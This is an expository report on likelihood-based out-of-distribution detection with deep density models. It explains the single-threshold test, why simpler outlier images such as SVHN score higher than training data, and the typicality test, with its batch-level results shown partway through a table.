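# Typicality tests and two-threshold rules for likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection

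## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a likelihood threshold

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that did not come from the distribution that produced a machine learning model's training data. One family of methods uses a density model, a generative model that assigns each input an exact or approximate probability or probability density. The simplest method rejects any input whose density falls below a fixed threshold. It dates from the 1990s and needs neither labels nor examples of unfamiliar inputs. But it fails often enough on images that researchers have spent years correcting it, usually by adding a second test.

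An in-distribution input is one drawn from the distribution behind the training data. An OOD input, or outlier, comes from some other distribution.

### Why a deployed system needs to reject inputs

A classifier returns an answer for any input. A network trained to sort chest X-rays will also sort a photograph of a bicycle, and its output may look normal. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that a model can be both wrong and highly confident on such inputs, and they name autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as settings where this matters. Bishop raised the same concern before deep learning, in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Engineers in industry had complained that they could not show a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and novel inputs were an important possible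 source of error. His test case was monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil mixed with other fluids.

A user who knows that an input was rejected as unusual can judge whether to trust the output and gather more information if necessary (Le Lan and Dinh, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, 2021). The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes rejection for novelty from rejection for ambiguity. Ambiguous inputs resemble the training data but sit between two classes. Density models address novel inputs, which fall where the training data are sparse.

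A density model needs only the unlabelled training data, whereas other detectors learn from class labels or known outliers. Morningstar and colleagues argue that a detector trained on particular outliers can become overly tuned to them and make confident errors on other kinds.

### Density models

A density gives probability per unit of length, area or volume, whereas the probability that a continuous quantity takes any one exact value is zero. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, gives the example of a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, which has density 1 throughout that interval. Doubling the number spreads the same total probability over an interval twice as wide, so the density drops to 1/2. Squeezing it into an interval of width 0.1 would raise the density to 10, so a density can exceed one. Inferring how often inputs occur near a high-density point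 requires knowing both the density and the volume of the high-density region.

Four kinds of density model recur in the literature on OOD detection.

A normalizing flow starts from a random vector $z$ with a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and passes it through an invertible, differentiable function $f$ to produce $x = f(z)$. To score an input, one runs the function backwards to find the $z$ that yields it, and applies the change-of-variables formula:

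$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) - \log\left|\det J_f(z)\right|, \qquad z = f^{-1}(x).$$

Here $p_Z$ is the density of the simple distribution and $J_f$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ scales a small volume around $z$. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains the formula by conservation of probability. The mass in a small neighbourhood stays the same as $f$ moves it, so the density falls where $f$ expands the neighbourhood and rises where $f$ contracts it. For example, a map that stretches one axis by 2 and another by 3 multiplies every area by 6 and divides every density by 6.

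Computing the determinant of an arbitrary $d \times d$ matrix takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, which is too slow for images. Image flows such as Glow and RealNVP therefore stack many coupling layers, which leave some coordinates unchanged and scale and shift the others by amounts computed from the unchanged ones. The Jacobian of such a layer is triangular, and the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales, as Chen derives, so these flows can compute exact likelihoods efficiently.

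Practitioners add a little random noise to an image's pixels before fitting a flow to them. Pixel values are whole numbers and density has no upper limit, so without the noise a flow could keep gaining likelihood by placing ever narrower spikes on those values. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise at a range of strengths, so the resulting likelihoods describe noisy images rather than the clean originals.

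Autoregressive models put the components of an input in order and predict each from those before it. The chain rule of probability turns the predictions into a joint density or probability,

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

which is again exact. PixelCNN does this pixel by pixel, and language models do it token by token. Scoring a given input is fast, since all the components are known and a network can often evaluate the factors in parallel. Generating a new one is slow because each component has to wait for its predecessors.

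A variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a hidden vector and feeds it to a decoder network, which returns a distribution over inputs. The likelihood of an input is an average over every hidden vector that might have produced it, which can't be computed exactly in practice when the decoder is a neural network. A second network, the encoder, produces plausible hidden vectors for the input, which are used to compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood called the evidence lower bound. A VAE-based detector usually thresholds this bound or a sampled estimate of the likelihood, so its likelihoods are approximate.

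Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise. The reversal can be a continuous flow, and a numerical solver can then estimate an input's likelihood by following the input along that flow. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) used 25 solver steps per input and, at each step, 25 random samples to estimate the local change in volume. More computation makes the likelihood estimate more accurate.

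### Log-likelihood, bits per dimension and entropy

The log-likelihood of an input is the logarithm of the density or probability that the model assigns to it. Researchers usually work with the logarithm because the density of an image is a product of thousands of factors. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model to raise the average log-likelihood of the training examples.

Log-likelihoods grow with the size of the input, which makes raw values hard to read. Researchers therefore often report bits per dimension:

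$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log p(x)}{N \log 2},$$

where $N$ is the number of values in the input, counting each colour channel of each pixel separately. Lower is better. For the flow model Flow++, a 2019 system, *Image Generation Models* (2026) lists 3.08 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs 32 pixels on a side. Each photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the average image costs about 9,460 bits, which corresponds to a log-likelihood of about −6,560 in natural logarithms. Guessing uniformly among the 256 levels of each value would cost 8 bits per dimension.

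Small differences on this scale correspond to very large differences in likelihood. If two such images differ by 0.1 bits per dimension, their likelihoods differ by a factor of about $2^{307}$.

Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood of samples from a distribution under that distribution itself:

$$H(p) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log p(x)\right].$$

A uniform distribution on an interval of width 2 has entropy $\log 2$. On an interval of width 1 the entropy is 0, and on anything narrower it is negative, which is possible only because these are densities. When a model $q$ scores data from $p$, the average negative log-likelihood equals $H(p)$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, a measure of mismatch that is never below zero. Training can shrink the mismatch but cannot touch the entropy. Varied data with high entropy will thus have low log-likelihoods even under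 a perfect model. (Inputs whose negative log-likelihood lies close to the entropy make up the typical set, on which the typicality test rests.)

### The single-threshold test

The basic detector compares the log-likelihood with one fixed value $\lambda$:

$$\text{reject } x \text{ as OOD if } \log p(x) < \lambda.$$

Le Lan and Dinh credit the rule to Bishop (1994), as do Morningstar and colleagues. Morningstar and colleagues report that Bishop trained a model on four classes of data, with 16 features per example, and that the threshold detected examples of a fifth class. They suspect that the low dimension of the data may have helped.

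The test relies on outliers having lower likelihoods than the training data, which Kamkari and colleagues describe as the natural expectation. A density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, so when training raises it on the training data, it should fall elsewhere. However, trained image models often assign certain outliers higher likelihoods than their own training data. This is possible because the constraint applies only to the total, and a region of tiny volume can have a very high density while contributing almost nothing to the integral.

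A density threshold is also only one way to choose which inputs to accept. Le Lan and Dinh stress that infinitely many regions hold 95 percent of the probability, so a detector meant to accept 95 percent of in-distribution inputs could use any of them. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density threshold accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96. Accepting everything except the interval between about −0.063 and 0.063 would also cover 95 percent of the probability, but it would reject the points of highest density.

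No region with the same probability has a smaller volume than the one a density threshold accepts. So if outliers are spread evenly over a bounded input space, no test with the same false alarm rate catches more of them. Real outliers are seldom spread evenly. Photographs of house numbers, for example, occupy a tiny, unusual part of the space of all possible pixel grids, so this result does not guarantee that a density threshold is the best test for detecting them.

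### Setting the threshold

Calibrating the threshold requires only in-distribution inputs that were not used in training. Models tend to fit their training examples a little too closely, so a threshold set on the training scores would be too high and reject too many new inputs.

One way to set the threshold $\lambda$ is to compute the log-likelihoods of 1,000 held-out inputs, sort them from lowest to highest, and use the 51st value. Barring ties, 50 of the values lie below $\lambda$, so it marks the 5 percent quantile. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly rejected, is therefore 5 percent. If $\lambda$ is −7,100, the detector will reject a new image that scores −7,350 and accept one that scores −6,600. It will also accept an image that scores −4,000, however strange the image is, because the rule has no upper limit.

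The false alarm rate on new in-distribution inputs will be close to 5 percent, with some variation from sampling error. Morningstar and colleagues set the threshold for their more elaborate score in the same way. They decide how many validation examples they are willing to discard and use the corresponding score as the threshold.

### Measuring detection

The calibration uses no outliers, so it doesn't determine how many the detector will catch. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs correctly rejected. If 820 of 1,000 test outliers score below $\lambda$, the detection rate is 82 percent. The share of rejections that are mistakes also depends on how common outliers are. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, a stream of 10,000 contains 100 outliers and 9,900 ordinary inputs. The detector catches 82 of the outliers and raises 495 false alarms, so about six rejections in seven are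 mistakes.

Raising $\lambda$ catches more outliers but also causes more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible $\lambda$ gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random OOD one, with ties counting half. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score −10, −12 and −15, and two outliers score −11 and −20. The in-distribution input has the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that outliers tend to score as more familiar than in-distribution inputs.

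AUROC lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold. But it averages over all false alarm rates, including those too high for practical use, so two detectors with the same AUROC can catch quite different shares of outliers at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

Papers differ on which class they call positive. If outliers are positive, the "true positive rate" is the detection rate. If in-distribution inputs are positive, it is the share of those inputs accepted, and the "false positive rate" is the share of outliers accepted. Both swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but doing only one turns 0.9 into 0.1. From here on, this report uses the terms false alarm rate and detection rate as defined above, and a higher AUROC always means better detection.

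### The image datasets

Most experiments train a density model on one public image dataset and use another as the source of outliers. Five names come up constantly:

- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes.
- SVHN: colour crops of house numbers from street-level photographs.
- CelebA: colour photographs of celebrities' faces.
- MNIST: greyscale images of handwritten digits.
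- FashionMNIST: greyscale images of clothing, shoes and bags.

Kamkari and colleagues use the greyscale sets at 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values per image, for their flows, and resize the colour sets to 32 × 32. The training set comes first in each pair, so "SVHN against CIFAR-10" means a model trained on house numbers, with photographs of animals and vehicles as the outliers. On that pair, their flow reaches an AUROC of 0.987 with the single-threshold test alone.

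## When unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones

In 2018 machine learning researchers widely regarded density models as a safeguard against the confident mistakes of classifiers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested that view in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained one Glow model on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then scored each on unseen images from its training distribution and on images from a different dataset. Under the FashionMNIST model, unseen clothing images averaged 2.958 bits per dimension and MNIST digits 1.833. Under the CIFAR-10 model, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and SVHN house numbers 2.389. Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood, so both models assigned higher likelihoods on average to the outliers than to unseen images from their own training distributions.

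The histograms showed the whole set of outliers shifted towards higher likelihoods, so these averages were not skewed by a handful of extreme images. Glow models trained on CelebA and on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, also scored SVHN above their own training data. A PixelCNN and a VAE failed on the same two pairs of datasets as Glow.

The obvious remedies did not work. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped, since SVHN had the lower bits per dimension throughout. Most of SVHN's advantage came from the log-determinant term of the change-of-variables formula, so Nalisnick and colleagues built a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every input, but it still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN.

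Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently reported the same reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in *WAIC, but Why?* and suggested that the typical set could explain it.

### Simpler outliers score too high

Kamkari and colleagues measured the failure with newer models and with the roles of the datasets exchanged. These are their AUROCs for the single-threshold test:

| Trained on | Outliers | Flow | Diffusion model |
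|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.087 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.921 | 0.877 |

An AUROC of 0.063 means that a random house number outscores a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 94 times in 100. When the model is trained on house numbers and tested against CIFAR-10 instead, the same test is nearly perfect. Better likelihood estimates do not fix the problem in diffusion models. When Kamkari and colleagues used more computation for each estimate, the ranking did not change, and the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST fell further.

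Outliers score too high when they are simpler than the training data. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a wider range of outliers. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.024 on images of a single colour, 0.001 on MNIST and 0.083 on SVHN. It was between 0.58 and 0.67 on more varied photographs such as faces and traffic signs, and 1.000 on random noise. PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, gave nearly the same figures. Across all the datasets, the correlation between an image's likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 and its losslessly compressed size was below −0.9. Compressed size alone would therefore detect outliers about as well as the trained model's likelihood.

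Serrà and colleagues also simplified images step by step, starting from random noise. They averaged the noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels on a side and enlarged each result to the original size. The likelihood rose at every step. But averaging random pixels also pulls them towards mid-grey, so the later images have less contrast as well as less detail, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two on the likelihood.

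### A model's own samples can score lower still

A model that scores house numbers highly still generates samples that look like its training data, and those samples often have very low likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues repeated their comparisons with generated images in place of the in-distribution test images. Their MNIST flow separates real digits from clothing perfectly, but the digits it generates score below the clothing almost every time, with an AUROC of 0.007. For the CIFAR-10 flow against SVHN, the AUROC is 0.014 with generated images and 0.063 with real ones.

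Exceptions include samples from the SVHN flow, which score higher than every other colour dataset (AUROCs of 0.967 to 0.984), and samples from the CelebA flow, which score higher than all but SVHN. Results for diffusion models conflict on greyscale images. Generated MNIST digits against FashionMNIST have an AUROC of 0.000 in the main comparison but 0.843 in a second one that used subsamples of 512 images. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC is 0.000 in both comparisons.

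### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the fact that an average log-likelihood combines a mismatch with an entropy. Let $P$ be the in-distribution, $Q$ the distribution of the outliers and $P_\theta$ the model, with density $p_\theta$. Writing out the average log-likelihood for $P$ and for $Q$ and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)\big] + \big[H(Q) - H(P)\big].$$

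The left side is positive when in-distribution inputs score higher on average, as the single-threshold test requires. The difference in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is normally positive too, because the model fits its own training distribution better than it fits the outliers. The entropy difference is negative when the outliers are less varied than the training data. The whole expression turns negative when

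$$H(P) - H(Q) > D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

If the model fits the training distribution $P$ better than the unfamiliar distribution $Q$, inputs from $Q$ can score higher on average only when $Q$ has lower entropy than $P$. This matches the direction in which the failure occurs.

Even a perfect model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Let the familiar distribution $P$ be a Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates of standard deviation 1, let the unfamiliar distribution $Q$ be a Gaussian with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, and let the model equal $P$ exactly. In each coordinate, the KL divergence from $Q$ to the model is 0.318 nats, while the entropy of $Q$ is 0.693 nats lower than that of $P$. The model's average log-likelihood is therefore 0.375 nats per coordinate higher on $Q$ than on $P$,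 or 1,152 nats higher in total.

Outliers can score higher on average even if most of them don't, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random in-distribution input. If outliers score higher by $\mu$ on average, and the difference between the two random inputs' scores has variance $\sigma^2$, then by Chebyshev's inequality this probability is at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the Gaussian example, $\sigma^2$ is 1,632 and the probability is more than 99.8 percent.

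Nalisnick and colleagues had already noticed that SVHN resembles the narrower Gaussian. Its pixels have roughly the same means as those of CIFAR-10 but smaller variances, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Summed over pixels, the variances of the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For the version of Glow with a constant log-determinant, a second-order approximation around the shared mean predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the model's parameters. The approximation is crude and does not apply to ordinary Glow, but moving either dataset's pixel values towards mid-grey did raise its likelihood, as expected if lower variance leads to higher likelihood.

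Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, but figures from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough calculation. A Glow model trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension on new SVHN images, and one trained on CIFAR-10 uses 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 images. These figures are upper bounds on the entropies. If they are taken as estimates, SVHN has about 1.41 bits less entropy per dimension than CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model uses 2.389 bits per dimension on SVHN, only 0.33 more than SVHN's own model. This penalty is much smaller than the entropy difference, so the CIFAR-10 model assigns higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

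Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy account by adding Gaussian noise to the SVHN images but not to the in-distribution images. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, the AUROC rose steadily with the strength of the noise and approached 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01, or roughly 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels. More entropy restored the expected ranking, but noise also makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours, so the result fits an explanation based on local features equally well.

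The decomposition is also an identity that holds for any model for which its terms are finite, so it does not explain why a model trained on images of animals and vehicles loses only a third of a bit per dimension on images of house numbers.

### Local features

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the reason inside the coupling layers of RealNVP. When the flow scores an image, each layer uses the visible pixels $x_v$, which it leaves unchanged, to compute a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$ for the hidden pixels $x_h$:

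$$y_h = \big(x_h + t(x_v)\big) \odot \exp\big(s(x_v)\big).$$

The log-scales add to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. However, a large scale also pushes $y_h$ away from the origin and into regions of low Gaussian density, unless $x_h + t(x_v)$ is close to zero. Hence an image gets a high likelihood when $-t(x_v)$ accurately predicts its hidden pixels.

With the usual checkerboard mask, every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and in almost any picture a pixel resembles its neighbours. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore predict the hidden pixels of digits accurately. Plain backgrounds are the easiest to predict, which helps explain why simple images receive such high likelihoods.

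Kirichenko and colleagues then made each layer predict one half of the image from the other half, so neighbouring pixels were little help. The flow still reproduced unfamiliar digits almost perfectly from the second layer on. The first layer had encoded the top half of the image in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it.

If these shortcuts cause the failure, blocking them should reduce it. In one arrangement, information about any part of the image had to pass through three layers before it could help predict that part again. FashionMNIST then scored above MNIST on average. Narrowing the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, so they could not copy their input, had a similar effect and left the likelihood of FashionMNIST unchanged. On CelebA, both changes helped, but SVHN still scored slightly higher than the faces. A flow trained on features from an image classifier instead of pixels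 ranked CIFAR-10 above SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.73.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) found that the training data had little effect on how Glow models ranked images by likelihood. They trained separate models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes), SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a general collection. For every pair of models, the rank correlation between their likelihoods for the same images was above 0.96. A Glow model trained only on patches of 8 × 8 pixels ranked images almost identically to the full models, with correlations above 0.95.

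They also combined pairs of images by taking the amplitudes from one image's Fourier transform and the phases from the other's. The result looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

The most informative experiment replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones. The new model fit FashionMNIST much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but its AUROC against MNIST was 0.81, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional version. The entropies of the two datasets had not changed, so entropy alone cannot explain the convolutional model's failure. The new layers must have changed the KL terms, raising the model's mismatch with MNIST more than its mismatch with FashionMNIST.

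Other comparisons support the same conclusion, but less clearly, because the models also received differently prepared images. For FashionMNIST against Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, Kamkari and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.085 with the flow and 0.952 with the diffusion model. Kim and Yoon used ResFlow, a flow without coupling layers, and got an AUROC of 0.880 for FashionMNIST against MNIST but 0.026 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

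Local features may also explain the low likelihoods of generated images. In a multi-scale flow, the latent coordinates that encode fine detail cluster tightly around zero for natural images, familiar or not, which raises their likelihood. When the flow generates an image, it draws these coordinates with standard deviation 1, so they are more spread out and don't raise the likelihood as much. Kamkari and colleagues, drawing on Schirrmeister and colleagues, offer this as a possible explanation for flows but regard the cause in diffusion models as an open question.

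### Estimation error

A model can be very accurate on average and still give a few unfamiliar inputs too much probability. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that this error explains why unfamiliar inputs can score higher than familiar ones. They doubt that the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers any probability at all, since nobody would expect to draw one from it even in infinitely many attempts. If they are right, a correct model would assign these images zero density, and any trained model that scores them highly has estimated the density wrongly.

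Their example shows how small the mistake can be. Suppose the in-distribution is uniform over 1,000,000 possible inputs, and the outliers are 10,000 other inputs. A perfect model gives each real input a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each outlier zero. Now move 1 percent of the probability from the real inputs to the outliers and divide it evenly:

$$p_\theta(\text{real input}) = \frac{0.99}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.99 \times 10^{-6}, \qquad p_\theta(\text{outlier}) = \frac{0.01}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

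Every outlier is now more probable than every real input, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. But the average negative log-likelihood of real inputs rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256 (Zhang and colleagues report 13.8255), a change that someone judging the model by its fit to held-out data would hardly notice.

This model would still generate an outlier once in every hundred samples, which is more often than image models seem to. A smaller error is enough when there are fewer possible outliers. With only 100, moving 0.01 percent of the probability to them brings each one above the real inputs, and the average rises only to 13.8156. Zhang and colleagues argue that smooth images such as house numbers may likewise be far fewer than textured ones, because many more combinations of pixels produce a texture than a smooth surface.

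Maximum likelihood training does little to prevent such errors, because it penalises a model heavily for giving real data too little probability but only slightly for placing some probability elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues go further and prove that, for any bounded density and finite training set, one can construct another density with the same values at all the training points and arbitrarily high values at any finite set of outliers. The construction keeps the original density in tiny balls around the training points and moves the remaining probability to tiny balls around the outliers. Such a model would do terribly on new in-distribution data, so the proof applies only to the training score. The example of Zhang and colleagues is more worrying in practice because the held-out score also stays good.

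The models can assign lower likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones if they are trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, and the flows learned to separate the two. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found that the in-distribution likelihoods could remain high. Both experiments used the outliers in training, which is impossible when the outliers are unknown.

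### How far the explanations are compatible

Kamkari and colleagues dispute that poor model fit explains why unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones. When a model's own samples are used as the in-distribution data, the model fits them by construction, yet outliers still score higher. This reversal can therefore occur without a mismatch between the model and the real data.

That is true, but it does not rule out estimation error as the cause of the reversals seen with real data. Zhang and colleagues' example produces the same pattern. Of the samples drawn from their flawed model, 99 percent are real inputs with a probability of $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, and every outlier has a higher probability. The AUROC of samples against outliers is 0.005. A perfect model would also give its samples and new in-distribution inputs the same spread of likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues' MNIST flow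 gives real digits higher likelihoods than clothing and generated digits lower ones, so its fit is imperfect.

The two positions are closer than the objection suggests. Kamkari and colleagues accept that a generally good model can depart from the true distribution in regions of tiny volume, and they credit the work on local features with explaining why familiar-looking outliers fall there. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem grant that model fit may be part of the problem. They reason that if the outliers lay entirely outside the true distribution and the model were perfect, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$ would be infinite and the outliers' average log-likelihood would go to minus infinity, which does not happen with trained models.

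The three explanations largely fit together for trained image models. Because these models rely on local features, their mismatch with unfamiliar images stays small. The simpler unfamiliar images then score higher than the training data because their entropy is low. The probability that the models wrongly assign to them can be too small to affect the usual measures of fit.

The main disagreement is about how a perfect model would score unfamiliar inputs. If the distribution behind CIFAR-10 gives house numbers zero probability, a single threshold on the model's density would reject them all. If it gives them even a little probability, their density could still be high, as in the Gaussian example. Density also depends on the coordinates used to describe the images, as Le Lan and Dinh stress. Zhang and colleagues find zero probability far more plausible, but acknowledge that no finite dataset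 can settle the matter.

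## The typicality test: rejecting likelihoods that are too high or too low

The typicality test rejects an input, or a batch of inputs, whose log-likelihood is too far above or below the in-distribution average, whereas the single-threshold test has no upper limit. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed the test and derived it from the typical set, which Claude Shannon introduced in information theory in 1948. The test catches many outliers that the single threshold misses, though probably not for the reason that first motivated it.

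### The typical set

Take $N$ independent draws from a distribution $p$ with entropy $H(p)$, and a small positive number $\epsilon$. The sequence belongs to the typical set if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) - H(p) \right| \le \epsilon.$$

By the law of large numbers, the average approaches the entropy as $N$ grows. For large enough $N$, the typical set has probability greater than $1-\epsilon$.

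A detector usually has to judge one image, so $N$ is 1 and the law of large numbers can't be applied across images. But the log-likelihood of one image is a sum of thousands of terms, one for each pixel value. If those terms are independent, their average also settles near its expected value, and Nalisnick and colleagues rely on this to apply the definition to single inputs. Pixels in real images are not independent, so the likelihoods of those images can vary much more than the argument suggests.

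### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

A standard Gaussian with $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, shows how far the typical set can lie from the point of highest density. Its log-density depends only on the distance from the centre:

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2, \qquad H(p) = \frac{d}{2}\left(\log 2\pi + 1\right).$$

Putting both into the definition with $N = 1$ leaves

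$$\frac{1}{2}\left| d - \lVert x\rVert^2 \right| \le \epsilon.$$

Points at a distance of $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$ satisfy this for any $\epsilon$, so the typical set is a thin shell, or annulus, near that radius.

A random sample's squared distance from the centre has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The log-density at the centre is therefore $d/2 = 1{,}536$ nats above that of the average sample, while the log-density of samples has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{d/2} \approx 39$ nats. About 95 percent of samples lie between 54.0 and 56.8 from the centre. The chance of drawing a sample within 50 of the centre is less than one in ten trillion, even though the density at distance 50 is $e^{286}$ times that of the average sample.

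Samples rarely fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. The density decreases with distance $r$ from the centre in proportion to $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the surface area of a sphere grows in proportion to $r^{3071}$. The probability density of a sample's distance is proportional to the product of the two, which peaks near $r = 55.4$.

A single threshold with a false alarm rate of 5 percent accepts everything within about 56.6 of the centre, including the centre itself, which the model would almost never produce. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, yet no sample resembles it. They saw something similar in their earlier model of FashionMNIST, which gave an all-black image a higher density than any other input they tried, but they never saw it generate one.

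### The procedure

Nobody can derive the shape of the typical set for a neural network, but checking whether an input belongs to it requires only a log-likelihood and an estimate of the entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues proceed as follows for a batch of $M$ inputs:

1. Average the negative log-likelihoods of the training examples. The result, $\hat{H}$, serves as the estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw $K$ batches of $M$ inputs, with replacement, from held-out in-distribution data. This is the bootstrap, a standard way to simulate repeated samples.
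3. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average negative log-likelihood and $\hat{H}$.
4. Set the threshold $\epsilon$ at a high quantile of these differences. The 99th percentile gives an intended false alarm rate of 1 percent.
5. Reject a new batch if its own difference exceeds $\epsilon$.

Only the last step happens after deployment, and it takes little computation beyond the likelihoods. No step uses outliers. The experiments used 5,000 held-out images and $K = 50$ simulated batches. With so few batches, the 99th percentile depends on the one or two largest differences, so the actual false alarm rate can differ from 1 percent.

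With $M = 1$, the acceptance rule becomes

$$-\hat{H} - \epsilon \;\le\; \log p(x) \;\le\; -\hat{H} + \epsilon,$$

which is a likelihood threshold with an upper limit added. Suppose $\hat{H}$ is 6,560 nats and $\epsilon$ is 600. The test then accepts log-likelihoods from −7,160 to −5,960 and rejects an image that scores −4,000, which a single threshold would accept. The limits are equally far from the average even when the likelihoods are skewed, and the upper one uses up some of the permitted false alarms, at the expense of outliers that score low.

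Larger batches make the test much more sensitive. Suppose single log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 500 nats and the outliers average 700 nats too high. Many single outliers will look ordinary, but the average of 25 inputs has a standard deviation of only 100 nats, so the average of 25 outliers will lie about seven standard deviations above the expected value. This works only if the whole batch comes from the same source. One outlier among nine ordinary inputs shifts the average by a tenth as much as ten outliers would. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that must decide whether to trust a classifier on each image has to judge the images one at a time.

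### Results on batches of images

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the same three kinds of model that had failed in 2018. NotMNIST, one of their outlier sets, contains images of letters in many typefaces. The table gives the percentage of batches that the typicality test rejected.

| Model and training data | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 | False alarms at M = 2, 10, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
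| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 | 2, 2, 1 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 | 3, 4, 5 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3, 4, 5 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37 | 94 | 96 | 3, 4, 4 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99 | 100 | 100 | 3, 4, 4 |
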